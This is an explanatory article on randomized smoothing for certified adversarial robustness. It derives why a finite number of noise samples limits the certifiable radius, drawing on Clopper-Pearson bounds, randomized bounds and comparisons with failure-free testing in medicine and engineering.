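# How the number of noise samples limits the certified radius in randomized smoothing

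## What does randomized smoothing guarantee, and why does it need samples?

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. It turns an existing classifier into a smoothed one, which returns the label the original gives most often to copies of the input with random noise added. If one label is common enough among those copies, a theorem guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Nobody can compute the label's exact probability for a modern neural network, so users estimate it from a finite number of noisy copies. The number of copies limits the size of change they can rule out, however robust the classifier is.

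Randomized smoothing is a defence against adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that are too small for people to notice but make a classifier return a different label. An attacker can usually find one for a photograph that a classifier labels correctly. Many defences seemed to work until someone built a stronger attack, so it is useful to have a proof that a defence works.

Smoothing with Gaussian noise gives a provable guarantee against perturbations measured by the ℓ2 norm. The norm of a perturbation δ, written ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an image perturbation of norm 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

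### The theorem

Randomized smoothing starts with an ordinary model f, called the base classifier, and adds independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate of an input x. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, is called the noise level. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to the noisy input. The top-class probability, p_A, is the probability that f gives that label to a single noisy copy of x. Both g and p_A are defined by the whole noise distribution, so they don't depend on which noisy copies are drawn.

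Cohen and colleagues proved that if p_A is greater than 1/2, then g returns the same label at x + δ for every δ with ‖δ‖ < R, where

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Here R is the certified radius, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function (the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value), and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A top-class probability of 0.8 gives a radius of 0.84σ, and 0.99 gives 2.33σ. The theorem holds for any classifier f, including a neural network of any size.

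The proof finds the worst f that fits the known facts. The noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud around x, and for a fixed perturbation δ, the noisy copies of x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. We know only that f gives the top label to some region of the input space, and that this region holds a share p_A of the first cloud. In the worst case, the region holds as little of the second cloud as possible, so it consists of the points where the ratio of the second density to the first is lowest. For two Gaussians with the same σ, that ratio at a point z is exp(aδᵀz + b), where a is positive and neither a nor b depends on z. The ratio therefore depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and the worst region is a half-space bounded by a flat surface perpendicular to δ. This argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical hypothesis testing.

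If the half-space contains a share p_A of the cloud around x, its boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The boundary is closer to x + δ by ‖δ‖, so the half-space contains a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the cloud around x + δ. That share is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and g returns the label that has more than half the probability.

The result is tight, meaning that no proof can get a larger radius from p_A alone, because for any perturbation longer than R, the half-space classifier has the right p_A and its smoothed version changes its answer. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) explains that if the runner-up label's probability p_B is also known, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which is larger than R whenever p_B is below 1 − p_A. Most work, including Voráček's *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024),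 nevertheless uses 1 − p_A in place of p_B, which gives back the one-sided formula. This reduces the radius only slightly if, as Cohen and colleagues observed, the probability left over from the top label tends to fall on a single runner-up.

This tightness concerns the worst f, so a particular g can be far more robust than its certificate. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example in which g returns the same label everywhere but the theorem certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero. They also attacked a smoothed classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, at σ = 0.25. Among inputs that it had classified correctly and certified at radius R, the attack succeeded within 1.5R on 17% and within 2R on 53%.

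The formula's behavior near p_A = 1 matters most for sampling, because R goes to infinity there. This limit makes sense because Gaussian noise can land anywhere in the input space, so f can give one label with probability 1 only if it gives that label almost everywhere. Near the limit, even a tiny increase in p_A can raise R substantially. For example, increasing p_A from 0.999 to 0.9999 raises R from 3.09σ to 3.72σ.

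### Why p_A has to come from samples

Computing p_A exactly requires integrating the Gaussian density over the region where f returns the top label. For a linear classifier with two labels, this region is a half-space, and a single evaluation of Φ gives the integral. For a deep network, the integral has no such formula, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates to integrate over.

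There is probably no efficient general method for verifying probabilities over a network's outputs. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) showed that counting the inputs on which a network violates a given property is #P-complete. (#P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, and its complete problems are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones, which involve only deciding whether a solution exists.) *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) points out that this counting corresponds to computing a probability under uniformly distributed inputs, so the general problem of verifying probabilities is #P-hard. The paper adds that this worst-case result does not determine which instances people can solve in practice.

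So far those instances are small. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on such a probability when the input is Gaussian. The method cuts the input space into boxes, proves for as many boxes as it can that the network behaves the same way throughout the box, and adds up the boxes' probabilities. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, the gap between the two limits was between 0.015 and 0.076 after roughly one to six minutes of parallel computation. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.65. Gaps of that size would be much larger than the differences near p_A = 1 that determine the radius, and Li and colleagues say that their method suffers from the curse of dimensionality in the worst case.

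Sampling avoids the problem because it only requires running f. Running the model once on one input is called a forward pass, and each forward pass on a noisy copy gives one vote for a label. The precision of the estimated vote share depends on the number of votes, not the number of pixels. In exchange, the user gives up certainty. Boetius and colleagues distinguish sound methods, whose proofs are always valid, from "probably sound" methods, whose proofs are valid with a probability fixed in advance. Smoothing with sampled votes is a "probably sound" method.

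### The CERTIFY procedure

Cohen and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm they call CERTIFY. For one input x it runs as follows.

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of x, run f on each, and take the most frequent label as the candidate. So few are enough because f usually puts most of its weight on one label.
2. Draw n fresh noisy copies and count the number k to which f gives the candidate label. The number n is the sample budget, 100,000 by default.
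3. From k and n, compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's probability. This is a number that exceeds the true probability with a chance of at most α, the failure probability, which is usually 0.001.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the candidate label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because the candidate was chosen for winning the first batch, so its count there is likely to overstate p_A. Even with fresh copies, the raw share k/n can't replace p_A, because it exceeds the true value about half the time, and every overestimate gives a radius larger than the theorem supports.

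The third step usually uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is computed directly from the binomial distribution. The bound is the smallest value of p at which the probability of getting k or more votes out of n is at least α. Lower values of p are ruled out because they would make a count that high too unlikely.

The procedure has hardly changed since 2019. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) uses the same two batches and the same Clopper–Pearson bound to certify perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints for recognising copies of an image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes the two batches as typical and reports that a tight bound usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 forward passes per input.

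### What the failure probability covers

α refers to a single event: the noise drawn for this one input happens to be so favourable that the lower bound lands above the true probability. Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − α over the draws, any label and radius that CERTIFY returns are correct. A wrong guess in the first step needs no allowance of its own. A label that is not g's answer has a true probability of at most 1/2, so CERTIFY could certify it only through the same kind of overestimate.

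If the bound lies below the true probability, the guarantee holds with certainty for every perturbation shorter than R, including the worst one. Setting α = 0.001 therefore limits the chance that the bound is too high, and does not mean that one attack in a thousand gets through. The attacker may even know the weights of f. But as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) makes explicit, the guarantee assumes that the system draws fresh noise for every query and that the attacker does not know this noise when choosing a perturbation.

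α is not a share of inputs either. Some methods do give guarantees of that kind. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed "probabilistic robustness", which asks a network to be robust with probability at least 1 − ε over the distribution of real inputs and so permits some inputs to be fragile. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the expensive certificate with a cheap test and use α for a limit on the average rate, over future inputs, at which the test approves a prediction that an attacker has flipped. They call this a marginal guarantee. CERTIFY's is pointwise: for each input separately, whether typical or strange, the chance of a false certificate is at most α.

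The small chance of error in each certificate adds up slowly over a test set. The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. (Another is the average certified radius, which counts misclassified and uncertified inputs as zero.) Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 on 500 ImageNet images. With α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates among 500 images is at most one half. They also give a formula for a lower bound on the true certified accuracy, which here is about 48% with 99.9% confidence. They left this correction out of their results because they considered it negligible.

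Voráček stresses that a confidence bound guarantees nothing about an individual estimate once the samples are drawn. The certificate is then either true or false, and α describes how often the procedure errs. Another limitation is that the certificate applies to g, which a deployed system can only approximate with another vote. The prediction algorithm of Cohen and colleagues abstains when that vote is too close, so an attacker who stays just inside the radius cannot change g's answer but may be able to force many abstentions.

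### One input, start to finish

In this invented example, σ is 0.5, α is 0.001 and the input is a photograph of a cat. Of the first 100 noisy copies, f labels 97 "cat" and 3 "fox", so "cat" becomes the candidate. Of 100,000 fresh copies, f labels 99,000 "cat". The raw share is 0.99 and the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, CERTIFY returns "cat" with a radius of 2.29 × 0.5 = 1.145. If p_A were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 1.163, so the uncertainty reduces the radius by less than 2%. If f instead labels 990 of 1,000 fresh copies "cat", the raw share is the same, but the bound drops to 0.976 and the radius to 0.99.

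A blurrier photograph might get 50,300 "cat" votes out of 100,000. The bound is then 0.498, so CERTIFY abstains, even though "cat" may well be g's answer.

At the other extreme, f might label all 100,000 copies "cat". The raw share would then be 1, and the theorem would give an infinite radius. The Clopper–Pearson bound is α^(1/n), which is less than 1, so the certified radius stays finite.

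## Why can n agreeing votes prove no more than α^(1/n)?

Suppose f gives the top label to each noisy copy with probability p. If the copies are independent, all n get that label with probability pⁿ, so a vote can be unanimous even when p is below 1. With n = 100 and p = 0.95, this happens in about 0.6% of runs. If a procedure may err in at most 0.1% of runs, 100 agreeing votes therefore can't prove that p is above 0.95. They can rule out p = 0.93, because 0.93¹⁰⁰ is only 0.0007. The highest lower bound on p that n agreeing votes can prove is the value at which pⁿ equals the failure probability α, which is α^(1/n). For n = 100 and α = 0.001, that is 0.933.

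The Clopper–Pearson bound gives the same answer. When k = n, the probability of k or more votes is pⁿ, which reaches α at p = α^(1/n). A smaller k gives a lower bound, so CERTIFY can never use a value above α^(1/n). At n = 100,000, the bound is 0.999931 for a unanimous vote and 0.999908 with one dissenting vote.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which uses the same bound to certify the reliability of AI agents, gives a short proof that the bound is valid for every p and every n. For a given true p, let k* be the smallest count such that the probability of k* or more agreeing votes is below α. The bound exceeds p exactly when the count reaches k*, so it exceeds p with probability below α. The proof uses no approximation, so it holds for ten votes as well as for 100,000. If p is above α^(1/n), no such count exists, because even a unanimous vote has a probability above α. The bound then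 never exceeds p, so the probability of error is zero, although the procedure allows up to α.

### How close to 1 the bound gets

Since α^(1/n) equals e^(−ln(1/α)/n), and e^(−x) is close to 1 − x when x is small,

1 − α^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/α)/n.

At α = 0.001 the numerator is 6.9. For n = 100, the approximation gives a gap of 0.069 between the bound and 1, and the exact gap is 0.067. For n = 100,000, both are 0.000069. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 copies, and with that many the highest possible bound at this α is 0.99931. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, the user can't rule out that f mislabels about 7 noisy copies in 10,000.

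Ten times as many votes make the gap ten times smaller. The failure probability α affects the gap much less because it enters through a logarithm. Lowering α from 0.001 to 0.0001 only raises the numerator from 6.9 to 9.2.

### The rule of three and failure-free testing

Doctors face the same problem when a side effect has not yet occurred. They usually work with 95% confidence, so α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is 2.996. After n patients without the side effect, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule's origin is unknown, but it was first discussed in the medical literature in 1975. Randomized smoothing usually sets α to 0.001, so after n agreeing votes the upper limit on the probability of a different vote is about 7/n.

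Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss the example of a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients, but the rule of three only limits its risk to 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. It would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction to show that the new agent is no worse.

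In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule, as some were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact limit, 1 − α^(1/n), from the Clopper–Pearson equation and use it to plan small trials. In one of their examples, a cancer drug causes hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, the researchers can say with 90% confidence that the rate under the treatment is below 31%.

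Engineers use the same formula for tests in which nothing fails. In *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items*, Benedict (1968) writes it as Rⁿ = 1 − γ, where R is the reliability and γ is the confidence. He traces the approach to Western Electric and Bell Telephone engineers in the 1920s. Benedict's components were single-use, so every test destroyed one. Demonstrating 99.9% reliability with only 70% confidence would have taken about 1,200 components, which Benedict considered too expensive in many cases. With the 99.9% confidence usual in smoothing, it would take about 6,900 components.

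Showing that a failure is very rare takes a very large number of trials. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The distance was 275 million miles, or about 12.5 years of non-stop driving for a fleet of 100 cars. A single death would increase the distance required.

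In all these examples, when no failure has occurred, the limit depends only on the number of trials and the chosen confidence, not on the actual risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that in drug regulation, the rule can paradoxically assign a side effect a higher frequency than it really has. Similarly, in smoothing, after 100,000 agreeing votes, an input for which f mislabels one noisy copy in a billion gets the same bound as an input for which it mislabels one in a million.

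### Why no better rule exists

When Cohen and colleagues introduced α^(1/n), they called it the tightest lower bound to their knowledge. It is easy to prove that no tighter bound is possible for rules that use only the votes and no further randomness.

Suppose some rule returns a number L greater than α^(1/n) after a unanimous vote, and suppose the true probability p lies between α^(1/n) and L. The vote is unanimous with probability pⁿ, which is greater than α because p is greater than α^(1/n). Each time that happens, the rule returns L, which is too high. So the rule errs with probability greater than α, and its guarantee is false.

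The limit holds whatever the rule returns after other votes. Being more cautious when 99,999 of 100,000 votes agree doesn't reduce the errors after a unanimous vote. A more elaborate formula or a sharper probability inequality can't raise the limit either, because the proof covers every formula.

An overestimate of p_A does not always make the certificate false, because g may be more robust than the theorem can show. But it does make the certificate false for the half-space classifier that makes the theorem tight. For any p above 1/2, such a classifier can have p_A = p, and its smoothed version then changes its answer just beyond σΦ⁻¹(p). A radius based on L would be too large, and the rule would certify it with probability greater than α. The limit therefore also applies to any method that goes straight from the votes to a radius without estimating p_A.

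This limit is a simple case of a general result about discrete data that goes back to Buehler in 1957. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (2026) states the result for data ordered from worst to best. Among all valid rules whose bound never falls as the data improve, one gives the largest bound for every outcome. For votes, that rule is the Clopper–Pearson bound. The general theorem needs the condition that the bound never falls because a rule could otherwise lower its bound after one outcome to raise it after another. No such trade can raise the bound after a unanimous vote, because the probability of that vote alone accounts for all the error allowed.

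### What the proof assumes

The derivation multiplies n probabilities, so the votes must be independent. If a programming error caused every noise vector to be used twice, 100,000 votes would contain only 50,000 independent ones, and the correct bound after a unanimous vote would be α^(1/50,000). If one noise vector were copied n times, the votes would always be unanimous, and the correct bound would be α, the same as for a single vote.

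Unequal probabilities do less harm. *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (2014) and *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (2022) study independent trials whose success probabilities differ, as they would if f changed slightly between forward passes. Both show that the Clopper–Pearson bound is then not always valid for the average probability. It remains valid after a unanimous vote, however, because the product of n probabilities with average p is at most pⁿ. Deliberately spreading the noise over different regions of the input space doesn't improve the bound without further knowledge of f, because f might return the top label equally often in every region, and the probability of a unanimous vote would then still be pⁿ.

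The proof also assumes that nothing is known about f. Every p between α^(1/n) and L has to be possible, because otherwise the cases in which the rule errs too often might never occur. A Bayesian prior, a probability distribution over p chosen before the vote, is one way to include outside knowledge. Benedict worked out the version in which all values of p are equally likely. The formula becomes Rⁿ⁺¹ = 1 − γ, so this prior has exactly the same effect as one additional agreeing vote.

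Other priors change the limit much more. For the 167 patients, Winkler and colleagues show that several priors which statisticians regard as neutral give very different limits, some arbitrarily close to zero. They recommend basing the prior on what doctors know. A prior centred on the old agent's risk gives a 95% limit of 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

A smoothing user could likewise argue that f is rarely wrong on noisy photographs and choose a prior to match. The resulting certificates would be right often enough, but only on average over inputs that resemble the prior, so the user would lose CERTIFY's pointwise guarantee. This seems a bad choice in security, because an attacker may be choosing the inputs.

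### A randomized bound

The proof leaves a loophole because it only covers rules that always return the same number after the same vote. When p is above α^(1/n), such a rule never errs, so its failure probability is 0 even though the user has allowed α. Voráček uses up this allowance by adding a random draw. The idea comes from Stevens, who proposed a randomized interval for proportions in 1950. Kabaila later extended it in *On randomized confidence intervals for the binomial probability* (2013).

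After counting k votes for the candidate label, the user draws a number w uniformly between 0 and 1. The randomized Clopper–Pearson bound is the smallest p above which

P(more than k votes) + w · P(exactly k votes) > α.

With w = 1, this is the ordinary bound. After a unanimous vote, the first term is zero because there can't be more than n votes, and the second is wpⁿ. Setting wpⁿ equal to α gives

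p = (α/w)^(1/n).

Since w is at most 1, the result is never lower than α^(1/n). If w is α or less, no p below 1 satisfies the inequality, so the bound is 1.

For any true p between α^(1/n) and 1, the rule errs with probability exactly α, the rate the user allows. The bound is too high only if the vote is unanimous, which has probability pⁿ, and w is below α/pⁿ, which has probability α/pⁿ. Because w is drawn independently of the votes, the probability of both is pⁿ · α/pⁿ = α.

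Voráček illustrates this with two votes and α = 0.05. The ordinary bound is 0, 0.025 or 0.224 when the candidate gets zero, one or two votes, so it is never too high if the true p is 0.5. The randomized bound is too high when both votes go to the candidate, which has probability 0.25, and w is also below 0.2. This happens with probability 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, which is exactly α.

Dividing α by w has the same effect on the bound as choosing a larger α in the first place. The median of w is 1/2, so the typical gain equals that of doubling α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, a unanimous vote leads to these bounds:

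| w | Chance of a draw this low or lower | α that would give the same ordinary bound | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.001 | 0.999931 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.002 | 0.999938 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.999954 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.999977 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |

The median draw reduces the gap by 10%, as much as 11% more votes would. This raises the certified radius from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. In the last row the radius is infinite, which happens with probability α after a unanimous vote.

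Voráček compared the two bounds on 500 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and found that they differed most at high values of p_A. With the ordinary bound, certified accuracy drops abruptly to zero at the largest radius that n votes allow. The randomized bound makes this drop more gradual because it gives some inputs a larger radius.

Voráček also proved, using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, that no other valid bound based on the votes has a better chance of ruling out values below the true p. This limits how much randomness can help. Even if p_A is exactly 1, the chance of getting a bound of q or more is at most α/qⁿ, for any q above α^(1/n). With α = 0.001, a user therefore has at most a 3.2% chance of reaching the bound that twice as many unanimous votes would guarantee, and at most a 0.2% chance of reaching the bound for ten times as many.

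### Is a randomized certificate worth having?

For scoring a classifier on a test set, the randomized bound gives a small improvement with no extra forward passes, and its failure probability is still at most α for every input. The added randomness is not a strong objection, because CERTIFY already uses random noise and can return different radii for the same photograph on two runs.

The case is much weaker for a certificate that someone will rely on for one particular input. If the draw was w = 0.01, the user gets the same certificate that the ordinary method would have issued with a 10% failure probability. The procedure still errs at most 0.1% of the time overall, but its errors are concentrated in the runs with low draws. Those draws also increase the radius the most, so a user who knows the draw was low should have less confidence in the radius.

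An infinite radius means that no perturbation can change g's answer. This is false for any g that ever returns a second label, so the user can recognise the certificate as false without another test. One infinite value also makes the average certified radius infinite, and among 1,000 inputs with unanimous votes, the chance of at least one such value is 63%. A user can replace the infinite radius with the ordinary one without losing the guarantee, because lowering a certified radius can't make it an overestimate.

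Cheating is also easier, because drawing a new w takes no further runs of f, while another try with the ordinary method takes n. A company could draw a thousand values of w and publish the certificate from the lowest. To prevent this, it would have to commit to w before counting the votes, in a way that outsiders can check.

Statisticians have looked for ways to avoid the separate draw. Kabaila discusses an interval proposed by Korn in 1987 that takes its randomness from the data. When all n votes agree, they can be ordered in only one way, so their order can't supply any randomness. It would have to come from the noise vectors.

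Another option is a fuzzy confidence interval, which gives each value of p a degree of membership between 0 and 1. *FRCI* (2026) notes that these intervals keep many of the advantages of randomized ones without an auxiliary random number. If the degree of membership is the probability that the randomized interval would contain p, then after a unanimous vote it rises from 0 at p = α^(1/n) to 1 − α at p = 1. This describes the evidence well, but a certificate needs a single radius, and therefore a single lower bound on p. Choosing the value of p with membership one half gives (2α)^(1/n), but always using that bound after a unanimous vote would lead to errors with a probability of up to 2α.

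## How large a radius does a given number of samples allow?

Putting α^(1/n) into the radius formula of Cohen and colleagues gives the largest radius that n votes can certify:

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

This is the radius limit. At α = 0.001 it takes these values:

| Sample budget (n) | Highest lower bound on p_A | Radius limit | Limit at σ = 0.25 | Limit at σ = 0.5 | Limit at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
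| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

Each row takes ten times as many forward passes as the row above it, but the gain in radius shrinks from 0.96σ to 0.74σ, then 0.61σ and 0.54σ.

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, illustrate the limit with a linear classifier, for which the true radius is the distance from the input to the decision boundary. With σ = 1 and 100,000 samples, the certified radius stayed close to this distance until roughly 4, then stopped growing as they moved the input farther away.

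Estimating the runner-up label's probability separately doesn't raise the limit either. After a unanimous vote the runner-up has no votes, but its probability could still be as high as 1 − α^(1/n), the value the one-sided formula already uses.

### How many samples a given radius needs

To find the smallest n that could certify a radius R, set the limit equal to R. Then Φ(R/σ) = α^(1/n), and taking logarithms gives

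n = ln α / ln Φ(R/σ).

Only the ratio of R to σ matters. At α = 0.001:

| Target radius | Smallest sample budget |
|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 |
| 2σ | 301 |
| 3σ | about 5,100 |
| 4σ | about 218,000 |
| 5σ | about 24 million |
| 6σ | about 7 billion |

These are minimums, because they assume that every vote agrees.

Cohen and colleagues wrote that certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence would take roughly 10⁵ samples, and *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) repeats the figure. The order of magnitude is right, but 100,000 samples can certify at most 3.81σ, and reaching 4σ takes more than twice as many.

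### Why the limit grows so slowly

Near p_A = 1, the radius is extremely sensitive to the bound on p_A, but the bound has almost no room left to rise. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) points out that the slope of the radius there exceeds 1,000σ per unit of probability. At the maximum radius for 100,000 samples, the slope is about 3,600σ. Another 100,000 agreeing votes would raise the bound by only 0.000035, which increases the maximum radius from 3.81σ to 3.98σ.

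The tail of the normal distribution determines how these effects balance. For large t, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t is approximately

e^(−t²/2) / (t√(2π)).

At the radius limit tσ, this probability equals the gap between the bound and 1, which is about ln(1/α)/n. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

t² ≈ 2 ln n − 2 ln ln(1/α) − 2 ln t − ln 2π.

As n grows, the first term outweighs the others, so the limit eventually grows like σ√(2 ln n). This approximation overestimates the limit at sample sizes used in practice. For n = 100,000, √(2 ln n) is 4.80, while the full expression gives 3.83, close to the exact value of 3.81.

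The radius limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of n, so for large n, doubling it means raising n to roughly the fourth power. Even at ordinary budgets, going from 2σ to 4σ takes about 700 times as many samples. Going from 3σ to 6σ takes more than a million times as many.

### How little the failure probability matters

Accepting a weaker guarantee increases the largest certifiable radius only slightly. At n = 100,000, raising α from 0.001 to 0.05 lifts the limit from 3.81σ to 4.01σ, a 5% increase, but false certificates could then be fifty times as common.

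Reducing α from 0.001 to 10⁻⁶ makes false certificates a thousand times rarer but lowers the limit only slightly, to 3.64σ. Because 10⁻⁶ is the square of 0.001, this lowers the limit exactly as much as halving the number of samples would. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy changed little when they varied α for an ImageNet classifier.

This makes it practical to guarantee many certificates at once. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so at α = 0.001 as many as ten certificates could be false on average. To keep the chance of any false certificate at or below 0.001, a user can divide α by 10,000. This works because the chance that at least one certificate is false is at most the sum of the chances for each one (the union bound). Each certificate then has α = 10⁻⁷, and the limit on the radius at n = 100,000 drops to 3.60σ. Raising it back to 3.81σ would take about 233,000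 samples per image.

Image segmentation needs this kind of correction because the model labels every pixel and a user may want all the labels certified together. In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) fix a threshold τ in advance and test whether each pixel's top-class probability exceeds τ. Pixels that pass get the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ), and the method abstains on the rest. On street scenes of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels with 300 samples, the share of correctly certified pixels declined gradually as they raised τ to 0.92. Above 0.92 it dropped suddenly, even for pixels the model always labelled correctly.

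The formula for the limit predicts this drop. Dividing α = 0.001 by about 2.1 million pixels gives 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the 300th root of that number is 0.931. No threshold above 0.931 can pass, even with a unanimous vote. The corresponding radius is 1.48σ, compared with 2.00σ for a single pixel.

Fischer and colleagues used the Holm correction, which is less strict than dividing α equally among the pixels. It sorts the pixels from strongest evidence to weakest and tests each one at a looser threshold than the one before. But the first pixel must still pass at α divided by the total number of pixels, so the correction can't move the drop.

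They also warned that dividing α among the pixels requires impractically many samples. This seems too pessimistic for pixels with unanimous votes. The number of samples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of pixels, so reaching the same radius for all two million takes only 3.1 times as many samples as for one. The harder problem, which they also identified, is that a single unstable pixel can prevent the whole image from being certified. Letting the method abstain on that pixel solves this problem.

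### What it takes to reach the limit

If the classifier assigns one of 100,000 noise samples to a class other than the top class, the certified radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.74σ. Ten such samples reduce it to 3.49σ, a hundred to 3.00σ and a thousand to 2.29σ. With one such sample, a user would need about 134,000 samples in total, all the others in the top class, to get back to 3.81σ.

Votes are rarely unanimous unless p_A is far above the lower bound that a unanimous vote gives. If p_A is exactly 0.999931, the highest lower bound that 100,000 votes allow, the vote is unanimous in only one run in a thousand, by the definition of the bound. On average, about seven votes go to other classes, which reduces the certified radius to about 3.5σ.

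For an even chance of a unanimous vote, p_Aⁿ must be at least 1/2, so 1 − p_A can be at most about ln 2/n. With 100,000 samples, this means f can mislabel at most about 7 noisy copies in a million. At that error rate, the theorem would give a radius of 4.35σ if p_A were known exactly. This is also about the largest radius that a million samples can certify when α is 0.001, because ln(1/α) is then almost exactly ten times ln 2. For a 90% chance of a unanimous vote with 100,000 samples, f can mislabel only about one noisy copy in a million, and the radius for a known p_A would be 4.74σ.

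### The drop at the end of certified-accuracy curves

Researchers usually plot certified accuracy against the radius. Cohen and colleagues observed that the curve for each σ falls gradually and then drops abruptly to zero. Súkeník and colleagues call this drop a "certified accuracy waterfall". With 100,000 samples, it occurs at radius 0.95 for σ = 0.25, 1.91 for σ = 0.5 and 3.81 for σ = 1.

The height of the drop is the share of test inputs that get the correct label in a unanimous vote. These inputs all have the same certified radius, so they all stop counting toward certified accuracy at the same point. Inputs with one dissenting vote have a slightly smaller radius, 3.74σ, and those with two have a radius of 3.69σ.

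The position of the drop depends only on n, α and σ, so it is the same for every model and dataset. In the results of Cohen and colleagues, certified accuracy on ImageNet with σ = 0.5 is 29% at radius 1.5 and zero at radius 2. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, it is 25% at radius 0.75 and zero at radius 1. Their summary table mistakenly lists 19% certified accuracy at radius 2 for σ = 0.5, which is impossible with 100,000 samples. Their detailed results show that the 19% belongs to σ = 1.

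With fewer samples, certified accuracy drops to zero at a smaller radius. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses 10,000 samples, which limits the certified radius to 1.60 at σ = 0.5. One of the paper's ImageNet classifiers with that noise level has a certified accuracy of 34.8% at radius 1.5 and zero at radius 2.

The zero at radius 2 shows only that 10,000 samples can't certify any image at that radius, not that the classifier is weak. With 10,000 samples, an image can be certified at 3σ only if at most three votes go to other classes, so more than a third of the images had a unanimous or nearly unanimous vote. Some of them might well be certified at radius 2 with more samples.

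### Is a larger noise level the way out?

The radius limit is proportional to σ, so raising it by increasing σ takes far less computation than drawing more samples. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 1 is 4σ, and certifying it takes at least 218,000 samples. With σ = 0.5, the same radius is 2σ and could take as few as 301.

For each budget there is a smallest σ that can reach a given radius. For radius 1 at α = 0.001, it is:

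| Sample budget | Smallest σ that can reach radius 1 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.31 |
| 100,000 | 0.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.23 |

For radius 2, all these noise levels double. To certify the same radius, a user with few samples has to add much more noise than a user with many.

If σ is too small, the certified radius falls well short of the true radius. For a linear classifier and an input at distance 1 from the boundary, the true radius is 1 for every σ. With 100,000 samples and σ = 0.1, the vote is practically certain to be unanimous, but the certified radius is only 0.38. With σ = 0.5, about 2% of the votes go to the other class, yet the certified radius is about 0.99.

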